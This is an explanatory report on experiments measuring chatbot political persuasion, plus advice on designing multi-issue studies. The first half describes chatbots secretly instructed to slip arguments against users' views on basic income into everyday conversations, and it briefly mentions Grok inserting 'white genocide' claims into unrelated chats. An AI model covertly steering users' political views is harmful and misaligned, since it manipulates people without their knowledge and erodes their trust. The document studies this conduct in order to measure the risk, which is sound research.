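Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that had to wait for its topic to come up. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Few elected officials talk about it, so most Americans were unlikely to have settled views. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The topic also relates to jobs, personal finances and the effects of AI on work, which should give a chatbot many chances to mention it.

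The researchers built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, in August and September 2026.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
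|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Told to argue against the person's view of basic income when the chance arose | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |

The covert instruction limited the chatbot to one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, but chose their own topics.

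Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100 and barely distinguishable from zero. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. That is not far below the 15.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed, so the AI in this study was quite capable of persuading people in an overt conversation.

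Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the overt conversation moved it by 21 points.

### Few openings and short remarks

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study.

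The 0.034 average covers the whole covert group, including people the chatbot never tried to persuade. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

The overt effect was about ten times the covert one. Counting only the people whom the covert argument reached doubles the covert estimate, but the overt effect is still about five times as large. The covert argument's limited reach therefore explains only part of the gap.

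Much of the remaining difference between the overt and covert effects probably arises because the chatbot said less about basic income in the covert conversations, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the overt one. People also answered the final questions immediately after the overt conversation, whereas the last covert remark might have been weeks earlier. But forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still twice the estimate for people who received the covert argument.

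More chances to argue did not lead to more persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to argue. The third of people with the most predicted chances went on to have an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change any more than the other group's. A second or third passing remark may add little to the first.

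An earlier test on the same service assigned participants a topic and found a larger effect. For about a week in July, the researchers told the chatbot to present social media as good for mental health, or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot hid its aim in this test too, yet the effect was five times that of covert argument about basic income. The two tests also differed in topic and in how freely the chatbot could argue, so the whole difference can't be attributed to assigning the topic.

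### Starting views and direction

Velez and colleagues checked whether people with stronger views changed their views less, an analysis they had not planned. They measured strength by how far a person's rating was from the midpoint of the five-point scale, which shows how extreme the view was, not how certain the person was of it.

The covert effect did not vary with how far people's initial views were from the midpoint of the scale. The overt effect was 0.08 standard deviations smaller for each step away from the midpoint, so someone at the end of the scale would move about 0.16 standard deviations less than someone in the middle. A lack of room on the scale can't explain this, because the chatbot argued against people's existing views. However, the pattern was no longer clear when the researchers left out people who had started neutral, so it is only weak evidence that firm views resist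 an overt argument. The covert result is even less informative, because an effect close to zero leaves little variation to detect.

The direction of the argument mattered in a less expected way.

| | Chatbot argued for basic income | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard basic income mentioned in the covert group | 65% | 56% |
| Covert effect (standard deviations) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Overt effect (standard deviations) | 0.22 | 0.42 |

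The chatbot could slip in a remark for basic income more easily than one against it, and its remarks against the policy often began by acknowledging the supposed benefits. In a full conversation, though, the case against was about twice as persuasive as the case for. The two covert effects are so small that the difference between them could easily be chance, but the results in the table suggest that the most persuasive stance may not be the one that fits most naturally into everyday conversation.

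### The same issue with larger effects

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested both AI models on 1,000 people from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. Each person had one conversation, either about basic income with a chatbot that opposed their view or about something unrelated. DeepSeek V3.2 moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation in the main experiment.

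All three figures come from a single overt conversation on the same issue, so the topic can't account for the differences, but the participants might. Those in the main experiment were registered voters who had already answered questions about basic income week after week, which may have made their answers steadier. The spread of attitudes may also have differed between the samples, which alone would change an effect expressed in standard deviations. If one team had reported 0.36 on immigration and another 0.82 on basic income, many readers would have attributed the gap to immigration being a harder topic on which to change people's minds.

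### How often politics comes up

Participants in the main experiment rarely raised well-known political issues. They had 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, or about 64 each. The last column is that average multiplied by each topic's share of conversations.

| Topic | Share of conversations | Conversations per person in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.03 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.2 |
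| War in Iran | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 2.9 |

At that rate, a chatbot that discussed abortion only when users raised it would have about one such conversation for every 40 users in eight weeks, while for immigration it would have about one for every five users. The participants were more politically engaged than the average voter, and the researchers paid them to keep talking, so ordinary users might have even fewer of these conversations.

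A company could have its chatbot raise the topic unprompted, but people would notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which quickly became news. Even with the restrained instruction used in the basic income experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

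Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

The first of these figures depends heavily on what counts as political. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, counts only conversations whose main subject is politics and puts the figure at about 0.5%. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. An explanation can still persuade, particularly if the chatbot chooses which facts to include.

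The amount of political conversation also changes quickly. The share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share for elections or voting. The basic income experiment ended about five weeks before the election, so it missed the period when a chatbot would have had the most chances to talk about voting.

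### Soft attitudes and rare conversations

People may be easiest to persuade on topics they seldom mention to a chatbot. Someone with no opinion on covenant marriage, for example, has little reason to ask about it. Basic income was unusual because a chatbot could work it into conversations about rent or job applications, but it was mentioned by the chatbot in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A chatbot would have fewer chances to mention most obscure policies. Choosing a topic for its large effect makes an experiment more efficient, but it can make the result a worse guide to ordinary use.

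Velez and colleagues think that people who raise politics with a chatbot probably follow it more closely than other users do, and that people who follow politics closely are usually harder to persuade. If so, multiplying the average effect in a survey experiment by the share of users who talk about politics would overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the survey average includes people who are easier to persuade. The researchers did not test this, and people may also bring up an issue because they are unsure about it, which could make them easier to persuade.

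Voting gives people a reason to ask about subjects they have hardly thought about. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help weighing options or deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who sees an unfamiliar name on the ballot may have no opinion and no party label to go by, but wants an answer that day. Voters in such contests could therefore have weak attitudes and also often ask a chatbot for help. Lin and colleagues' results on psychedelics suggest that a chatbot could have a considerable effect there, although their participants had not asked for the conversation, and a commercial chatbot is usually meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

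### What one issue leaves unknown

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election, citing Zaller and the campaign experiments by Kalla and Broockman. Their experiment did not test this because it covered only basic income. Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots won over a fifth of people on immigration, which challenges the expectation for overt conversations.

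Covert persuasion might work differently on a prominent issue such as abortion. Someone who asks about abortion expects to hear about it, so the chatbot could argue for several paragraphs without seeming to change the subject. Conversations about abortion would be rarer than those about money, but each might resemble overt persuasion more than a passing remark does. The gap between overt and covert persuasion, which was tenfold on basic income, could therefore be wider or narrower on other topics.

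A company might also have its chatbot push users to the left or right in general, instead of arguing about one policy. The chatbot could then try to persuade users whenever they brought up abortion, immigration, the economy or another political topic, so it would matter less that any single topic rarely comes up. Velez and colleagues point out that this would change the chatbot's answers to many more questions and give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

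Comparing covert persuasion on two issues would take a very large experiment. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, the covert effect of 0.034 had a standard error of 0.018. If researchers ran a second experiment of the same size on a polarized issue where the true effect was zero, the difference between the two results would have a standard error of about 0.025 (0.018 × √2). They would usually fail to detect a true difference of 0.034. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 11,000 people per issue.

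## How to build and analyse a balanced set of issues

Researchers who want a general estimate of AI persuasion need to test many issues. Before the main experiment starts, they have to decide which issues the estimate should cover, find a list of them, draw a sample from it, and try out the stances on people who won't take part in the experiment.

### Define the claim and find a list

A claim about "political issues" is too vague, because it could include the choice of a president. "Policies that national pollsters asked British adults about in 2025" is much better, because anyone can check whether a given issue belongs. The definition should also cover the people, treatment, outcome and context, which Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish in *Elements of External Validity* as four things that can limit how far a result generalises. An experiment run in June on 48 randomly chosen policies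 tests only the chatbots it used, and people may respond differently when the news changes.

Researchers should take their list of topics from an outside source, because if they pick issues by hand they may favour those on which they expect a large effect, even without meaning to. Poll archives such as Roper are one source, and Hackenburg and colleagues took part of their pool of issues from YouGov's website.

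Every list of political issues favours some kinds of issue over others. The ten stances in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* came originally from ISideWith.com, a website that collects popular American political issues, so obscure policies were unlikely to appear. A list of all the bills introduced in a legislature would contain far more of them. Researchers can combine two lists if they remove duplicates and record where each issue came from.

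### What "balanced" can mean

A set of issues can be balanced in one way and lopsided in another.

| What the researchers balance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Left-wing and right-wing stances | Every issue is famous |
| Prominent and obscure issues | All the prominent stances are left-wing |
| Issues that divide the parties and issues that don't | All the divisive issues are also the prominent ones |
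| Starting positions, so that they average 50 | Half the stances start at 10 and half at 90 |

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used two issues, with one left-wing and one right-wing stance in the first experiment, but both were long-running national disputes. The 60 stances used by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were well balanced by political side and policy area and had an average starting rating of 50.1 out of 100. But they can't show how persuasive a chatbot is on a typical issue, because the researchers chose them for their large effects.

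A balanced set may also differ from a representative one. If 80% of the policies on a list are obscure, a set that is half obscure and half prominent gives prominent policies too much influence on the average. Researchers can correct this by weighting the results, but only if they know how common each kind of issue is on the list.

### Sort the issues before drawing them

A simple random draw may include too few issues of an uncommon kind. Suppose 10% of the policies on a list are prominent but don't divide the parties. A random draw of 48 policies would contain about five of these on average, but about one draw in eight would contain two or fewer.

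Stratified sampling avoids this by sorting the list into groups and drawing from each. Four groups would be enough to separate salience from party division:

| | Parties divided | Parties not divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent** | Immigration | Disaster relief |
| **Obscure** | A point of labour law | Licensing of electric scooters |

With 12 issues from each group, researchers can compare prominent and obscure issues that divide the parties to a similar degree. If all the prominent issues were as partisan as immigration and all the obscure ones as nonpartisan as scooter licensing, they could not tell whether prominence or partisanship explained a difference in persuasion. Each group should also cover many policy areas. If most of the obscure issues were about transport, for example, the results for that group might apply only to transport.

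Researchers can measure salience by counting news stories from the past few months. Party division is harder to look up for obscure policies, so they might first draw 100 policies, measure the party gap on each in a pretest, sort them, and then draw the final 48. They should record each policy's chance of selection, since the weights depend on it.

Researchers should also publish the code they used to draw the issues. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), Simonsohn and two colleagues describe the usual choice of materials in psychology experiments as "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible". They propose Mix-and-Match, a stratified draw that others can repeat. Another team could then also draw new issues from the same list, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends for replications.

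### Write stances that a chatbot can argue both ways

For each issue, researchers can write one statement, such as "the city should license electric scooters", and have the chatbot argue for it with some people and against it with others. If the chatbot argues only one side, a small effect could mean that people are hard to persuade on the issue or that this side has a weak case. Using the same statement for both sides also prevents differences in wording, such as a drawback mentioned in one stance but not the other.

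A balanced set of issues needs proposals from both the left and the right, such as raising the minimum wage and cutting inheritance tax. The chatbot can then take a left-wing position either by supporting a higher minimum wage or by opposing a cut in inheritance tax. If every statement proposed more government spending, arguing in favour would always mean taking the left-wing side, and a study could not separate the effect of arguing for a proposal from the effect of arguing for the left.

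Arguing both for and against each policy also evens out how far support can move on the scale, because a policy whose average support has little room to rise has plenty of room to fall.

### Pretest the stances on other people

In the pretest, people who won't take part in the main experiment rate the stances and report how certain they are and how much they care. They don't talk with a chatbot, so each person can rate many stances, though not all 100. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) warns that answering many items may tire people and make their answers less valid, and proposes giving each person only some of the items.

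If 1,000 people rate 20 stances each, every stance gets about 200 ratings. Suppose 100 of them come from each party, and ratings within a party have a standard deviation of 25 points. The party gap then has a standard error of 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points. If the measured gap is 10 points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 17, so the pretest will put some borderline issues in the wrong group.

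Dropping every stance on which people feel strongly narrows a study's claim from policies in general to policies with moderate support. Researchers who drop any of these stances should report how many they dropped and why.

Researchers also need to check separately that the model will argue each side of an issue. Five attempts per side is a weak test, because a model that refuses a fifth of the time would still comply on all five about one time in three. With ten attempts, it would comply on all of them about one time in nine.

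In the main experiment, participants should again rate their position, their certainty and the issue's personal importance before the conversation, because the conversation may change how certain they are. Someone the chatbot has just persuaded may feel less sure. If certainty were measured afterwards, persuasion could then seem to work best on unsure people even if everyone had started out equally sure.

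Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants beforehand to rate their confidence and the importance of the issues on scales from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged about 63 and importance about 43, so participants were fairly confident about issues that many of them didn't care much about. Recording only one of these ratings would have missed the difference.

### Issues that people name themselves

Pollsters' lists leave out issues that pollsters haven't thought to ask about. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (Velez, 2024) describes a way to build a list from participants' own answers while a survey is still running. Each participant writes about an issue that matters to them. A language model turns the answer into a short survey item, and filters remove items that are offensive or nearly identical to earlier ones. The participant then rates their own item and several from other participants.

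A program called a multi-armed bandit chooses which of the other items to show. It mostly shows items that earlier participants rated highly, but keeps testing the others.

In September 2023, Velez used this method to ask 820 Americans how important various issues were to them personally. He started the list with eight categories from Gallup's polls, including immigration, crime and inflation. Participants added issues that a pollster might well have missed, such as privacy protections and candidate transparency. The highest-rated items were mostly about living costs and healthcare. Gallup's "Race Relations" and "Ethics, Moral, and Family Decline" were among the lower-rated items.

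The main drawback for a persuasion experiment is that the bandit favours important issues, on which people tend to hold firm views. Velez suggests that giving every item an equal chance of being shown could be better when researchers want the full range. He also proposes using the method as a pilot to supply questions for a later study. A persuasion researcher could run the survey first, then draw issues from the finished list with known probabilities.

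The same subject can also appear on the list several times. "Healthcare Affordability", "Healthcare Costs" and "Universal Healthcare" were separate items in the 2023 survey, so a random draw would give healthcare at least three chances of selection. A stricter filter might merge them, but it might also merge items that differ. When Velez tested filters for a survey about political rumours, one setting treated "Biden is a tax cheat" and "Trump is a tax cheat" as duplicates.

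If everyone in the main experiment discusses their own issue, researchers can't separate the effect of the issue from the effect of caring about it. They could randomly assign half the participants to discuss their own issue and half to discuss an issue that someone else named. Both halves would discuss roughly the same mixture of topics, so a clear difference between them would come from discussing one's own issue.

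### Divide the participants

Suppose researchers draw J topics at random and divide N participants evenly among them. On each topic, half the participants talk with the persuasive chatbot and half are in the control group. The control group has to rate the same topics because ratings may drift more on some topics than on others.

Each topic has N/J participants, so chance in assigning them gives its estimate a variance of 4σ_y²J/N. The topic's true effect also differs from the typical effect, with variance σ_ψ². Averaging J independent estimates divides both parts by J:

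variance of the estimated typical effect = σ_ψ²/J + 4σ_y²/N

The second part does not depend on the number of topics, so spreading people over more topics does not make the average less precise. Clifford and Rainey's values for party cues (σ_y = 1.87 and σ_ψ = 0.18 on a seven-point scale) give the following standard errors.

| Topics | 1,000 participants | 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.184 |
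| 10 | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| 48 | 0.121 | 0.046 |

A study of 1,000 people on ten topics estimates the typical effect better than a study of 10,000 people on one. Going from ten topics to 48 cuts the error by a third with 10,000 participants but hardly reduces it with 1,000, because most of the remaining error then comes from having so few people.

Rainey and Clifford recommend using 25 to 50 topics and 20% to 50% more respondents than usual. A rough calculation for AI persuasion gives similar numbers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 19 points around their predicted values, a single-topic study of 1,000 people reports a standard error of 1.2 points. If true effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 1,330 people on 25 topics, or 1,140 on 50, to estimate the typical effect with the same precision.

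Comparing two kinds of topic takes many more people. With the same figures and 30 topics of each kind, researchers would need about 10,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between partisan and nonpartisan issues.

### Partial pooling

The average effect across topics can be estimated precisely even when the estimates for individual topics are very poor. With 1,000 people split across 48 topics, each topic has about 21 people. If the chatbot's true effect were 9 points on every topic, the 48 estimates would typically range from about −10 to 28. A newspaper could use them to rank the issues on which AI is most dangerous, although the differences between issues would be due entirely to chance.

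A hierarchical model reduces this problem by moving noisy estimates towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Clifford and Rainey tested one on data from a very large experiment on strengthening Americans' support for democracy and found it worked well. Rainey and Clifford also report how it performed on four populations of topics with known true effects. All four had a typical effect of 0.36, but they differed in how much the effects varied between topics.

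| True effects | True standard deviation | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary a lot | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Vary a little | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.003 to 0.09 |
| All the same | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 to 0.09 |
| Take only two values | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.91 |

The estimates are close enough to be useful. But the estimate was the same for a little variation as for none, so the model can show only that topics differ little, if at all. In the last row the estimated standard deviation is right, but it doesn't show that the topics form two separate clusters.

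To see whether effects differ between stimuli, Simonsohn recommends plotting every result in order of size, next to the range expected if all the true effects were equal. In one of his examples, students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, they chose Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (23% and 22%). Yet they chose one of these men 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and only 13% when it was expansive, and pose had a significant effect for about half the partners when analysed individually.

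Partial pooling can also make topics look too much alike. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 stances, by at least 2 points each. But each stance had only about eight people per group. If the true reductions had a standard deviation of 3 points across stances, the model would give a stance's own data only about a tenth of the weight. A stance on which disclosure made no difference would still get an estimated reduction of about 6 points, because the average was nearly 7. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion on every issue.

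To estimate each topic's effect with a standard error of 2 points, researchers would need about 360 people per topic, or more than 17,000 for 48 topics.

### Uneven arguments

A team that studies one issue can check the chatbot's arguments carefully. With 48 issues and two directions, there are 96 sets of arguments to check, and some will be much stronger than others. The chatbot may be able to cite dozens of studies on the minimum wage and hardly any on scooter licensing. If it then shifts attitudes less on scooters, the reason may be that it had less evidence to cite, rather than people's prior attitudes.

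Researchers can ask independent raters to read conversations from every topic and score how many relevant facts the chatbot gave and how accurate they were. Comparing topics with similar scores would remove part of the problem but not all of it, because some policies have more evidence behind them than others.

### Change the mixture afterwards

Researchers who have separate results for each group of issues can calculate the average effect for a different mix of issues. For example, suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points on obscure issues and 4 points on prominent ones. The average effect would be 8 points if half the issues were prominent, and 6 points if three-quarters were.

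| Obscure / prominent | Calculation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 | 10.4 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 | 8.0 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 | 6.4 |

Two teams could test the same chatbot on the same public and report persuasion effects of 10.4 and 6.4 points, and both could be correct for their own mix of issues.

Reweighting works best when every group contains many topics. Suppose a study has 40 obscure issues and 10 prominent ones, and true effects within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points. For the 30/70 mixture, the choice of topics alone would give the average a standard error of 0.68 points, because 70% of the weight falls on only ten issues. With 25 issues in each group, the standard error would be 0.46 points. Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of issue that the study left out, such as contests between candidates.

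### Who should set the weights

How to weight the issues depends on what the result is for. Equal weights for every policy on a pollster's list are reasonable for a claim about the policies that pollsters ask about. For a claim about the issues that people care about most, the weights could come from importance ratings like those Velez collected. For a claim about everyday chatbot use, the weights should reflect what people discuss. Participants in the basic income experiment talked about economic problems 45 times as often as abortion, so abortion would get very little weight.

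A campaign would probably not choose its issues at random. If true effects average 9 points across issues with a standard deviation of 3, the largest effect among 20 random issues would be about 14.6 points. A campaign that could identify that issue would persuade people much more than the average effect suggests.

Researchers should choose and publicly record the main weights for each group of issues before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever weights give the most striking number. They should also publish the effect and its uncertainty for each group. Without running a new experiment, an election regulator could then give most of the weight to prominent partisan disputes, and a chatbot company could weight the results to match the topics its customers raise.
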